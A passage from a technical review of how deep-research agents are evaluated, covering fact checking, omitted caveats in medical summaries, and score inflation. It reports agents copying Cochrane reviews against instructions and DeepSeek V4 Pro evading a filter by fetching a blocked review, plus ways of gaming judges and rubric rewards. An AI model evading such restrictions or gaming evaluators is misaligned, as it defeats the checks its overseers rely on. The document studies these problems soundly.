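|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% |

These rates are probably higher than users would normally see. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of their 100 tasks because two other agents had made many errors on them, and they altered the other 25 so that no correct answer existed. A claim marked "fabricated" can also be true, since a model can recall a fact that none of the pages mention. Two annotators labeled about 8,800 items from 20 runs outside the benchmark, with a kappa of 0.83, and Zhan and colleagues used the agreed labels to refine their checker.

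They also traced how errors might lead to other errors. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started such a chain occurred in the first third of the research. The links between errors are only possible ones, because the method infers them from whether one statement follows from another. Still, this pattern is a reason to check an agent's early notes before it builds a report on them.

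### Errors that the cited pages do not reveal

A checker that reads only the cited pages will pass a false claim if the page contains the same mistake. *DRACO* tests for correct facts more directly. About half its criteria state a specific fact that the report must get right, so the judge is given the answer. On these criteria, Perplexity's agent scored 67.9%, Gemini's 54.9% and OpenAI's o3 agent 51.4%. A report loses the same credit for leaving out a figure as for getting it wrong, so OpenAI's score doesn't mean that half of what its agent wrote was false.

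Perplexity built the benchmark from its own users' requests, and its own product came first. But the design also worked against that product, because the requests came from users who had been dissatisfied with its answers and the specialists revised any rubric on which it scored above 90%. *DRACO* reports no figures for agreement between its judge models and people. Perplexity's best version scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, but 50.4% with GPT-5.2. The top four systems and their order were the same with all three judge models tested.

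Facts also change after a source is published. To catch the outdated blood-pressure figure in the veloprine passage, a checker would have to search for the journal's correction. In *DREAM*, Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that a checker should have the same tools as the agent it checks. Their checker is an agent that can search and call other tools. It combines fixed measures with criteria it writes for each question, including checks on whether information is current and the reasoning holds. In controlled tests, it was more sensitive to factual errors and outdated content than existing benchmarks.

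The approach needs no reference report, so it can work on any new question. But the checker chooses its own criteria, and if it searches the same way as the agent that wrote the report, it may miss the same facts.

A report can have a good source for every sentence even when the question it addresses has no correct answer. Zhan and colleagues altered 25 questions so that each had conditions nothing could satisfy. Gemini recognised none of these questions as unanswerable, Grok recognised 2, OpenAI 7, Perplexity 8, Qwen 18 and Salesforce 20. The high counts for Qwen and Salesforce do not show better judgment, because both agents also failed to answer any of the 25 similar questions that did have answers. OpenAI answered 7 of those, the most of any agent.

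### Agents' health conclusions compared with Cochrane reviews

The most demanding comparison uses Cochrane systematic reviews, which gather the available studies on a medical question and assess their quality. One review can take a team of experts more than two years. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) turned the objectives of 9,214 reviews into questions and used the reviews' conclusions as the answers. Its main test used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended.

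Language models split both the agent's answer and the review's conclusions into atomic facts. GPT-5.4 mini then measured coverage by checking how many of the review's facts appeared in the answer. To measure factual precision, it labelled each fact in the answer as supported, contradicted or not supported by the review. Precision is the share of supported facts multiplied by one minus the share of contradicted facts. If the review supports 50% of the answer's facts and contradicts 10%, precision is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45.

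Two doctors labelled a sample of the facts, spending about six minutes on each. They agreed with each other on 69% of the precision labels and 83% of the coverage labels. The judge model agreed with them about as often, on 70% and 85%. Against the doctors' final labels, its F1 for coverage was 0.87, higher than the 0.72 to 0.76 for rubric criteria in *ResearchRubrics*. This fits the idea that it is easier to judge whether a text contains a fact than to judge its reasoning or presentation. But the 0.87 is probably somewhat too high, because Jung and colleagues used the same sample to choose the best of 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings.

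Some agents with open web access found the Cochrane review and copied its conclusion, despite instructions not to use Cochrane. Jung and colleagues therefore also ran the test with a filter that removed the reviews and pages about them from the search results. DeepSeek V4 Pro got around an early version of the filter by recalling a review's identifier and requesting the article from a medical database. With the filter on, the F1 of OpenAI's o3 agent fell from 0.508 to 0.337.

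In the filtered test, the o3 agent's answers contained 31.5% of the facts in the reviews' conclusions. Of the facts in its answers, the reviews supported 45.0%, contradicted 6.3% and neither supported nor contradicted 48.7%. Facts in the last group are not necessarily wrong, because the judge compared answers with the review's abstract and plain-language summary, which could leave out a true detail from one of the trials.

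Contradictions are better evidence of error. The o3 agent had at least one in 73% of its answers, but this figure is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. With about 30 facts per answer, a judge that wrongly marked 2% of facts as contradicted would report at least one contradiction in almost half of entirely correct answers.

Products already in use had similar problems, even though they could find the reviews. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, covered 52% of the facts, and 51% of its answers contained at least one contradiction. Google's AI Overviews covered 34% of the facts, and 56% of its answers contained at least one contradiction. Jung and colleagues read the logs of 20 agent runs and found mistakes in combining the evidence in 18 of them and mistakes in finding or choosing sources in six.

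Most of the agents in these studies date from 2025 or early 2026. In September 2026 Jung and colleagues tested seven newer models with the filter on, using 185 reviews published since July 2025. Six of them are:

| Model | F1 | Coverage | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.411 | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.324 | 46.3% | 28.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.323 | 40.2% | 32.9% |
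| GLM-5.3 | 0.321 | 43.0% | 29.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.312 | 48.1% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.299 | 37.2% | 30.0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than the o3 agent's 0.337, mainly because it covered more, but the two were tested on different sets of reviews. Claude Opus 5.5 covered the most but had the lowest precision. Jung and colleagues found in the earlier test that longer answers tend to have higher coverage and lower precision, which may explain this result.

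As a check on the method, the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews were graded as if an agent had written them, and they scored 0.95. Splitting a report into facts and judging each one therefore lowers the score only slightly when the content matches the reference. The test doesn't show what a second team of experts would score if it answered the same questions independently.

### One company's agent across the studies

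Most of these studies tested OpenAI's deep research agent, though not necessarily the same version, so comparing its scores across studies shows how much a score depends on the test.

| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Checklist based on the prompt | 85.0% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Rubric by well-informed generalists, with partial credit | 66.4% |
| *DRACO* | Specific facts stated correctly | 51.4% |
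| Jung and colleagues | Facts from a Cochrane review's conclusions, with the review filtered out | 31.5% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Claims fabricated or misattributed, on difficult tasks | 22.1% |
| Jung and colleagues | Facts contradicted by the Cochrane review | 6.3% |

In the first four rows, the score falls as the list depends more on knowledge that isn't in the prompt. The tasks and judges also differ, so the list is not the only cause. But someone who commissions a report on an unfamiliar subject can usually write only the kind of list that depends least on such knowledge, and agents score highest on that kind.

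A report with few contradicted facts can still contain many that lack support. In Jung and colleagues' data, facts that the review neither supported nor contradicted were almost eight times as common as contradicted ones. VeriScore's annotators had found the same pattern. A reader who checks a flagged claim will therefore find a lack of evidence more often than proof of a mistake, and will have to decide whether to search further, soften the claim or leave it out.

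## Omitted caveats and misleading combinations of true facts

A report can mislead even when every claim in it is true and has a sound citation. It may omit a condition that limits one of its findings, or present true events in an order that suggests a false cause. Someone who checks the claims one at a time will pass all of them.

### Five true claims and three missing caveats

Suppose someone asks an agent whether pelorine, an imaginary migraine drug, works, and the report contains this passage:

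> The main trial of pelorine enrolled 600 adults with migraine at 24 hospitals. Doctors randomly assigned patients to pelorine or a placebo. At the end, patients on pelorine had three fewer migraine days a month than patients on the placebo. Most side effects were mild.

All five claims are true, and the journal article they cite supports them. The article also contains three caveats that the passage leaves out:

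- The trial admitted only people under 50 with no other illness.
- 38% of the pelorine group dropped out, compared with 12% of the placebo group.
- Treatment lasted eight weeks, although patients would normally take a drug like this for years.

A 60-year-old with heart disease could read the passage and expect the drug to help her, which the trial doesn't show. Factual precision and citation support are both 5/5, or 1.0. Coverage depends on how the answer key treats the caveats:

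| The three caveats in the answer key | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Vital, like the other five facts | 5/8, or 0.63 |
| Okay, and worth half a vital nugget each | 5/6.5, or 0.77 |
| Okay, and not counted toward recall | 5/5, or 1.0 |
| Missing from the key | 5/5, or 1.0 |

Even the score of 5/8 doesn't show what is wrong. A passage with all three caveats and only two of the other facts would get the same score, though it would be much less likely to mislead.

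### Whether judge models notice an omission

Zhang's experiment on incomplete answers tested two designs besides report-side and reference-side splitting. A holistic judge assessed the answer for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without splitting it. Another judge split both the answer and the reference in a single call. Each of three datasets supplied 200 questions with two answers each. One answer was always a word-for-word copy of the reference. The other was half the required answer on ASQA and on QAMPARI, whose questions have lists of answers. On TruthfulQA, it was usually a misconception. The judge chose "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported".

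The table shows the percentage of the faulty answers that each judge labelled correctly:

| Faulty answers and judge | Report-side | Holistic | Reference-side | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete (ASQA), Opus-4.6 | 55.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| Incomplete (ASQA), GPT-4.1 | 16.0 | 46.5 | 87.0 | 61.0 |
| Incomplete (ASQA), Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5 | 45.5 | 74.5 | 52.0 |
| Wrong (TruthfulQA), Opus-4.6 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
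| Wrong (TruthfulQA), GPT-4.1 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Wrong (TruthfulQA), Gemini Flash Lite | 93.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 93.5 |

On ASQA, reading the whole answer worked better than splitting it into facts, and it used fewer tokens. Splitting the reference into facts worked better still, but used 28% to 29% more tokens than reading the whole answer. Listing the facts in both the answer and the reference in one call used about a third more tokens than listing only those in the reference, and caught fewer omissions. An evaluator who wants to check both coverage and precision may therefore do better with two separate calls, although Zhang did not test that.

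On TruthfulQA, the ranking of the report-side and holistic designs reversed. Report-side splitting was at least as accurate overall as the holistic design for every judge, and significantly more accurate for Gemini Flash Lite and for Sonnet-4.6, a fourth model tested only on these two designs. A misconception contradicts the reference, so comparing claims one by one exposes it.

Telling the judge to consider completeness did not raise its score on a sample of 50 ASQA rows. Opus-4.6 scored 78% with a report-side prompt that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness", the same as with the original prompt. It scored 88% to 94% with holistic prompts. Report-side judges did much better on QAMPARI, where they recognised 86.5% to 95% of the incomplete answers. Those answers were plain lists cut in half, and a short list may be easier to notice than a missing condition in a paragraph.

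All these labels are artificial, and every omission counts as a fault. Zhang also labelled 60 rows by hand and disagreed with nine of the automatic labels. In all nine cases, Zhang accepted an ASQA answer that had been automatically labelled incomplete. One of these answers gave the date when the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, as the question asked, but not the date when Congress passed it.

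Those nine rows reversed the ranking of the three designs. With the automatic labels, Opus-4.6 got 59 of the 60 rows right using the reference-side design, 55 using the holistic one and 53 using the report-side one. With Zhang's own labels, the counts were 50, 52 and 54. The other two judges' rankings also reversed. The differences are small and depend on one person's labels, and that person may have seen the judges' verdicts before labelling. But the disagreement is real, because someone who asks about ratification may not care when Congress voted, while someone considering pelorine needs to know that 38% of patients stopped taking it. A reference-side judge will report both omissions unless the key marks which facts are vital.

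Harmless omissions could be common in practice. Zhang had two models write 100 answers to ASQA questions and counted them all as complete without checking. Reference-side judges accepted only 19% to 36% of them. Some of the answers really were incomplete, so the rejection rate isn't a false-alarm rate, but a reader who investigated every missing detail would have a lot to check.

### How caveats disappear

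A splitter can separate a finding from the condition that limits it. The splitting rules in *CREDENCE* turn both "A but B" and "A because B" into two claims, A and B. "Patients on pelorine improved, but 38% dropped out" becomes two true statements, with nothing to show that the dropouts cast doubt on the improvement. "Patients dropped out because pelorine made them dizzy" becomes "Patients dropped out" and "Pelorine made patients dizzy". Both could be true even if most patients left for another reason.

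The same rules do preserve some hedges. They require the model to keep reporting verbs and never to turn a reported intention into an event, so "the company said it would run a longer trial" shouldn't become "the company ran a longer trial". *CREDENCE* checks this with a list of 27 verb forms, such as "claimed" and "estimated", so it can miss a form that isn't on the list.

Splitting does more lasting damage when an evaluator uses it to build the answer key. If the splitter reduces the article's main result to "Pelorine reduces migraine days", dropping the age limit and the eight weeks, a report sentence that also omits them will match the nugget perfectly, and no later step can detect the omission.

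Pyramid weights can also hide a caveat, as with veloprine's liver injuries. If all five summaries of the pelorine article included the passage's five facts and only one included the caveats, the passage would score 25 of the 28 available points, or 0.89.

Whoever writes the key often doesn't know about the caveat. A generalist who has read only the article's abstract may not have seen the dropout rate. Zhang simulated a poor reference by keeping only its first sentence and leaving the original labels unchanged. On ASQA, the accuracy of the report-side and holistic judges fell by 20 to 24 percentage points. The shortened references no longer contained much of what the answers had left out.

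Finally, the sources themselves may omit the caveat. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025), two specialists checked each of 150 published trial articles against 37 items from CONSORT, a standard list of what a trial report should contain, and a third settled their disagreements. About 15% of the items were missing or inadequate. Of the articles, 62% didn't adequately explain how staff were kept from knowing which treatment the next patient would get, and 56% didn't adequately report recruitment dates. Neither an agent nor the person writing the key can take these details from an article that lacks them.

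### Summaries that broaden the findings

A caveat can also vanish when a model rewords a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

- A result about particular patients becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "bariatric surgery is associated with a lower incidence of cancer".
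- A result in the past tense moves into the present.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

One trial in their sample tested dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. Its abstract concluded that, at two specified weekly doses, the drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving their blood sugar. This description omits the doses, the 26-week period, the comparison with a placebo and the finding on body mass index. A judge model might still mark "dulaglutide improves blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes" as supported, since the trial did find an improvement.

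Six of the ten models drew broad conclusions significantly more often than the original abstracts did. For 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already had a broad conclusion, the table shows how many percentage points higher the figure was for the summaries:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
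| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse in every model family except Claude and roughly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Setting the models' temperature (the randomness of their output) to 0 rather than 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

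They also compared the models' summaries with summaries of the same articles that medical experts had written for the journal service *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. If 30% of the experts' summaries had one, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would, making broad conclusions about 2.3 times as common, not 4.85 times.

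These figures measure wording, and broader wording isn't always wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from "did not result in" to "does not increase" as an overgeneralisation, without judging whether the evidence justified it. They also tested the models no later than March 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. Someone checking a report can still use the method by comparing the subject, tense and strength of each important conclusion with those in the source.

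Broad statements can also mislead. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models differed in how they interpreted statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which don't specify how many people benefit. A judge model may therefore mark a statement "supported" after interpreting it as a weaker claim than the one the reader takes away.

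Unsupported claims can be a bigger problem than selective reporting. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries averaged 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims and 2.71 for reporting positive and negative findings in a balanced way. The sample is small, and the models saw only seven fields from each trial's registry record, none dedicated to dropouts or side effects, so a summary could look balanced against that record and still omit something the full article would have included.

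### True events in a false order

A report can also mislead by the order in which it presents true facts. Suppose patients in the pelorine trial began dropping out in March, and the manufacturer lowered the dose in May in response. A report might read: "The manufacturer lowered the dose. Patients began to drop out." Both sentences are true, but together they suggest that patients left because the lower dose didn't work.

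*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested whether automatic evaluators can detect summaries that combine true facts misleadingly. Its test set, MontageLie, has 1,303 source texts from television transcripts and books, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new summary that presented the events as if they had happened in the new order. The program reversed 80% to 90% of all pairs of events in the easiest cases and only 5% to 15% in the hardest. Two annotators checked 200 of the false summaries and found that almost all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

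The table shows how often each evaluator would score a correct summary above a false one, in per cent. Guessing would give 50.

| Evaluator | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, one fact at a time | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore, one sentence at a time | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text at once | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, facts and their order | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

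FActScore did no better than guessing, although the same model averaged 64.2% when it read the whole text. This is expected, because each event is still true after shuffling. It is less clear how often research agents make this kind of mistake, because MontageLie consists of fiction that a model deliberately rearranged. The judges were also small models by current standards, so a newer model reading the whole text might do much better.

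Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore to add a check on order. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as that octopuses have three hearts, and verifies both kinds. It then compares the order of the correct events in the two texts. The score is:

DoveScore = α × (share of events that are correct) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptive facts that are correct)

Here α is the share of all facts that are events, and the order score is the share of event pairs in the right order. If a report has five events and five descriptive facts, all correct, but reverses four of the ten event pairs, its factual precision is 1.0 but its score is 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.8.

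### True claims that suggest a false conclusion

Fact-checkers call a true but misleading statement a half-truth. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines it as a partially true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. But an agent's report can mislead by omission without any intent to deceive. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) defines a half-truth by its effect, as a factually accurate statement that leaves out evidence that would make its implied conclusion much less plausible.

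In their example, a politician says unemployment is at a 50-year low and concludes that the government's policies are working. The figure is correct, but most of the new jobs are part-time or gig work, and many people who gave up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The politician also omits that hiring was strongest in hospitality and retail, but this does not undermine the conclusion.

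Their method, TRACER, tries to tell these two kinds of omission apart:

1. It finds evidence that is relevant to the claim but absent from it.
2. A language model writes down the conclusion that the claim implies.
3. The model lists assumptions on which the conclusion depends, supposes that each is false, and asks whether the conclusion would still hold.
4. If it would not, TRACER looks for omitted evidence about that assumption and reconsiders the verdict.

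The pelorine passage implies that people with migraine would benefit from taking the drug. This implication assumes that most of them could keep taking it, so the dropout rate matters. The number of hospitals that took part doesn't affect the implication, so a report could safely leave it out. TRACER thus gives a reason to treat the dropout rate as vital regardless of how many people mentioned it.

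Tang and colleagues tested TRACER on political claims rated by PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation that rates a claim "true" only if it is both accurate and complete. On 2,000 test claims, adding TRACER to an existing checker raised its accuracy from 78.3% to 81.9%. Across the systems they tried, the F1 for half-true claims rose by up to 16 points. However, the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, so journalists had already found the missing context. Only 93 of the test claims were fully true, too few to measure precisely how often TRACER would wrongly flag a sound claim.

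Working out what a message implies may be easier than explaining why it misleads. In *RCMN* (2026), models given a message and some of its context could often identify how readers would probably interpret it. They were much less reliable at explaining how it misled, particularly when the cause was an omission.

### Writing caveats into the answer key

Counting the three pelorine caveats as vital nuggets lowers the passage's coverage from 1.0 to 0.63 and lists each omission. Zhang's reference-side results suggest that a judge model can then find most of these omissions. He and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they asked 16 models to compare the 150 trial articles with CONSORT. The best F1 was 0.887 for recognising adequately reported items but only 0.385 for missing or inadequate ones.

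The two tasks differed in ways that matter for writing a key. Zhang's judges were given the missing content, while He and colleagues' models were given only general requirements, such as saying whether the trial's methods had changed. A frequent error was to decide that a requirement didn't apply because the article didn't mention it. The models also had to list only the items that failed or didn't apply, so any item they overlooked counted as adequate. A safer prompt would ask for a verdict on every item, with a quotation for each one marked present.

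A caveat nugget should also be specific, such as "38% of the pelorine group dropped out, compared with 12% on the placebo". A vaguer nugget, such as "The report discusses the trial's limitations", would match a stock sentence about the need for more research. A report could also state the benefit in its summary, give the dropout rate 14 pages later, and still have complete coverage. If readers are likely to stop at the summary, the key should require the caveat there.

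This works only if someone knows which caveats to list. CONSORT can help with trials because its checklist includes the eligibility criteria, the number of patients lost and the dates of follow-up, which would lead whoever writes the key to all three pelorine caveats. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) uses a more general method for misleading news, comparing an article with other sources and writing out the fact it lacks. For pelorine, the other sources might include the trial registry and a regulator's review. The comparison could also recover a dropout rate missing from the journal article, if at least one of the other documents gives it.

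### Keeping conditions attached to claims

Several recent splitters are designed to keep a claim's conditions while still producing small units. The splitter by Magomere and colleagues must preserve relationships such as conditions ("if X, then Y"), concessions ("even though X, Y") and attributions ("X says Y"). *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* puts context that the splitter has inferred in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show the checker which words are the splitter's interpretation, which is more likely to be wrong than the original text.

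Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, store each complex claim as a basic fact with separate qualifiers. A careful sentence about pelorine would become:

- Basic fact: pelorine / reduced / migraine days
- Qualifier: patients / under 50 with no other illness
- Qualifier: duration / eight weeks

The judge sees the whole claim but can mark any part as wrong. If only the duration is wrong, the claim scores 2/3, and the checker knows which part to correct. A method that scores the whole claim as one unit would give it zero.

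Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores with human scores for 157 biographies by ChatGPT. TriQua's average error was 0.079 to 0.085, depending on the model, while VeriScore's was 0.087 to 0.090. The improvement is small, and biographies contain few of the conditions that limit a medical finding. On short claims with the evidence supplied, TriQua usually did better than the other two splitting methods tested, but checking claims without splitting them did best overall. With the largest model, the F1 was 86.2% without splitting, 85.9% for TriQua and 83.6% for VeriScore.

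None of these splitters can restore a condition the report never stated. If the report contains only "pelorine reduced migraine days", TriQua has one unit to check and can score it 1/1. Including the conditions in the answer key's nuggets would address this. A report that gave the benefit without the age limit or the eight weeks would then match only part of the nugget, and the judge should mark it as partially supported.

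### Checking how claims fit together

DoveScore did much better than FActScore but beat a plain reading of the whole text by only one percentage point, and it did slightly worse on the hardest cases. It also checks only the order of events. A report can get the order right and still wrongly present one event as the cause of the next, or present two trials of different patients as confirming each other.

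Checking every relationship between claims would be impractical, because a report with 109 claims has 5,886 pairs. A checker can instead start from the report's main conclusions, list the claims that each one depends on, and ask whether the sources support the step from those claims to the conclusion. Words such as "therefore", "led to" and "despite" mark many of these steps. Others, like the one about the lower dose of pelorine, are implied only by the order of the sentences.

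### A separate reading of the whole report

Reading a text as a whole caught some faults that claim-by-claim checks missed, on both ASQA and MontageLie. But two of the three judges tested with all four designs still missed more than half the incomplete ASQA answers when reading this way, so it can't replace an answer key. In *LiveResearchBench*, judge models' overall ratings of reports often disagreed with people's, so asking a specific question is likely to be more useful than asking for a grade. For the pelorine passage, a checker could ask what a patient would conclude from it and which facts in the cited article would change that conclusion.

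Specialists' written comments can also identify problems that a scoring scheme misses. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) compared summaries by experts with summaries by three language models. The standard scores showed only a small gap between them, but the specialists' comments revealed larger differences, especially in how relevant the summaries were to treating patients and how deeply they interpreted the research. The study was small, because the specialists had little time for detailed marking, and the summaries date from early 2025. Its results still suggest leaving room for comments outside the checklist. For example, a specialist could point out that eight weeks of evidence is not enough for a migraine drug that people take for years.

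## What happens to the scores when systems are built to raise them

Most of the agreement figures so far come from systems whose developers weren't trying to raise the score being tested. For these systems, a fact-level score tracks quality because finding the right facts is the usual way to score high. A system designed or trained to raise the score may do so in other ways, even if no one is trying to cheat, and the score is then a less reliable sign of quality. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

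### Repeated and trivial claims

Factual precision is the easiest score to raise. Suppose a report on veloprine makes ten claims and six are true, for a precision of 60%. Adding ten true but trivial statements, such as "Veloprine is a drug", raises precision to 16/20, or 80%, although the four false claims remain.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, measured how far this can go. They trained two small models to write biographies in two bad styles, one consisting of facts that are true of almost anybody and the other repeating a few easy facts. They then scored the biographies with FActScore, with and without a correction of their own:

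| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the correction, GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, scored 28 points higher by writing trivia than Mistral did by writing normally.

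CORE filters claims between the splitting and judging steps. It gives each claim a weight of −log P, where P is the estimated probability that the claim is true, given only a stock statement such as "this person exists". A claim with a P of 0.95 has a weight of 0.05, and one with a P of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. CORE then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another, which removes repeats. It leaves out any claims that follow from the stock statements and calculates precision on the rest.

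CORE also changes the scores of ordinary texts. On medical questions, Mistral's normal answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, so scores with and without CORE aren't comparable. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that CORE stops every way of inflating precision. It also gives surprising facts more weight, whether or not they are important. An obscure detail of veloprine's chemistry would get a high weight even if no patient needed it.

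### When the writer and the evaluator share a method

Trivia doesn't raise coverage, because it matches nothing in the answer key. Coverage becomes unreliable when the report writer uses the evaluator's model, prompts or answer key. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raised an early form of this worry, pointing out that a model good enough to judge documents could also retrieve and rank them.

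Upadhyay and colleagues later concluded from TREC 2024 data that UMBRELA, the passage grader used with AutoNuggetizer, could replace human assessors for ranking search systems. Clarke and Dietz disagreed. Their evidence included a run that a team had deliberately built around a language model's relevance judgments. It ranked 5th by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by the assessors' grades.

Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to set the final order of its results. Among the top 60 systems, Kendall's tau between the automatic and human rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, meaning the two rankings disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs of systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 when UMBRELA judged their results but only 0.68 to 0.72 when human assessors did.

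The same reordering consistently improved results according to the assessors, so an honest developer has good reason to use it and will weaken the measure without meaning to. The simulation is an extreme case because it reused the organisers' own UMBRELA labels. Some of the fall in tau may also occur because systems that share a final step get similar human scores, and assessors had judged only 27 queries.

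The two sides were partly describing different situations. Most of the systems that Upadhyay and colleagues studied didn't contain the judge, while every system in the simulation did. Human assessors also make many mistakes, but a developer can't consult them thousands of times while building a system.

The same problem affects reports. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes Crucible, a report writer that makes its own list of nugget questions, finds passages that answer them, and turns each passage into a cited sentence. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz and colleagues used Crucible to test Auto-ARGUE on 19 requests from 2024. People had written the answer keys for these without any help from a model. The researchers gave Crucible different pieces of inside knowledge and measured the change in its scores:

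| Crucible's inside knowledge | Effect on Auto-ARGUE's scores |
|---|---|
| The judge's citation prompt, for filtering its own sentences | Citation support rose by 18% to 20% |
| The answer key | Coverage rose by 44% to 59% |
| The key and the judge's prompts | 0.97 to 0.99 on coverage, citation support and two related measures |

Dietz and colleagues regard the near-perfect scores as artefacts. When they compared two of the reports for one request, they couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts, although one of the researchers trusted the filtered report's citations more.

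Results from TREC 2025 also suggest that filtering brings some real improvement, but that the automatic score overstates it. On RAGTIME, filtering raised Crucible's citation support from 0.83 to 0.99 according to Auto-ARGUE, but every filtered version scored between 0.97 and 0.99, too close together to tell the versions apart. Assessors judged the citations in the RAG track, and their scores could still separate versions of the system, ranging from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks used different requests, so the gap between the two sets of scores doesn't measure how much Auto-ARGUE's scores are inflated.

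A writer may also guess the key without seeing it. *Too Many Questions* (Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of generating up to 20 nugget questions per request. The paper's method, PrefNugget, has a model compare pairs of systems' answers and write questions that the stronger answer handles much better. On some measures, its rankings agreed most closely with NIST's. On two of the three tracks tested, however, questions that a model wrote from the request alone did surprisingly well, and five of them often seemed to be enough. The model was older than the test collections, so it couldn't have memorised them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the collections may be too easy, or that the organisers used language models to develop the topics. In either case, a report writer with a similar model could anticipate much of what the evaluator will look for.

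Dietz and Yang, in *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, entered PrefNugget in both halves of the ACL workshop's competition. As a judge, it ranked systems with a tau of 0.39 against the official ranking. It also supplied Crucible's questions, which helped produce the highest F1 of the 16 runs, 0.586. That run copied its sentences word for word from the sources, which gave it a citation support of 0.965, compared with 0.684 for a version that rewrote them. Sources reliably support sentences copied from them, but citation support doesn't measure whether a report made of quotations is useful.

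### Nuggets and rubrics as training rewards

Training a model to raise a score puts much more pressure on the score than designing a system to raise it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a judge model scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extended this to questions with no single correct answer by using a list of criteria for each question, sorted into essential, important, optional and pitfall.

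The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy criteria can then make up for missing a critical one. If mentioning veloprine's liver injuries is worth 5 points and ten easier items are worth 1 each, a report that covers all the easy items but omits the injuries scores 10/15, while one that mentions the injuries and covers four easy items scores 9/15.

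Training on rubrics can raise benchmark scores substantially. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a small open research agent this way, and its average on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6, about level with the 64.9 of OpenAI's deep research agent. People had written or checked the benchmarks' rubrics, so the agent hadn't merely learned to satisfy its own training criteria. But the benchmarks reward much the same qualities as the training did, and Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward didn't always mean a higher benchmark score.

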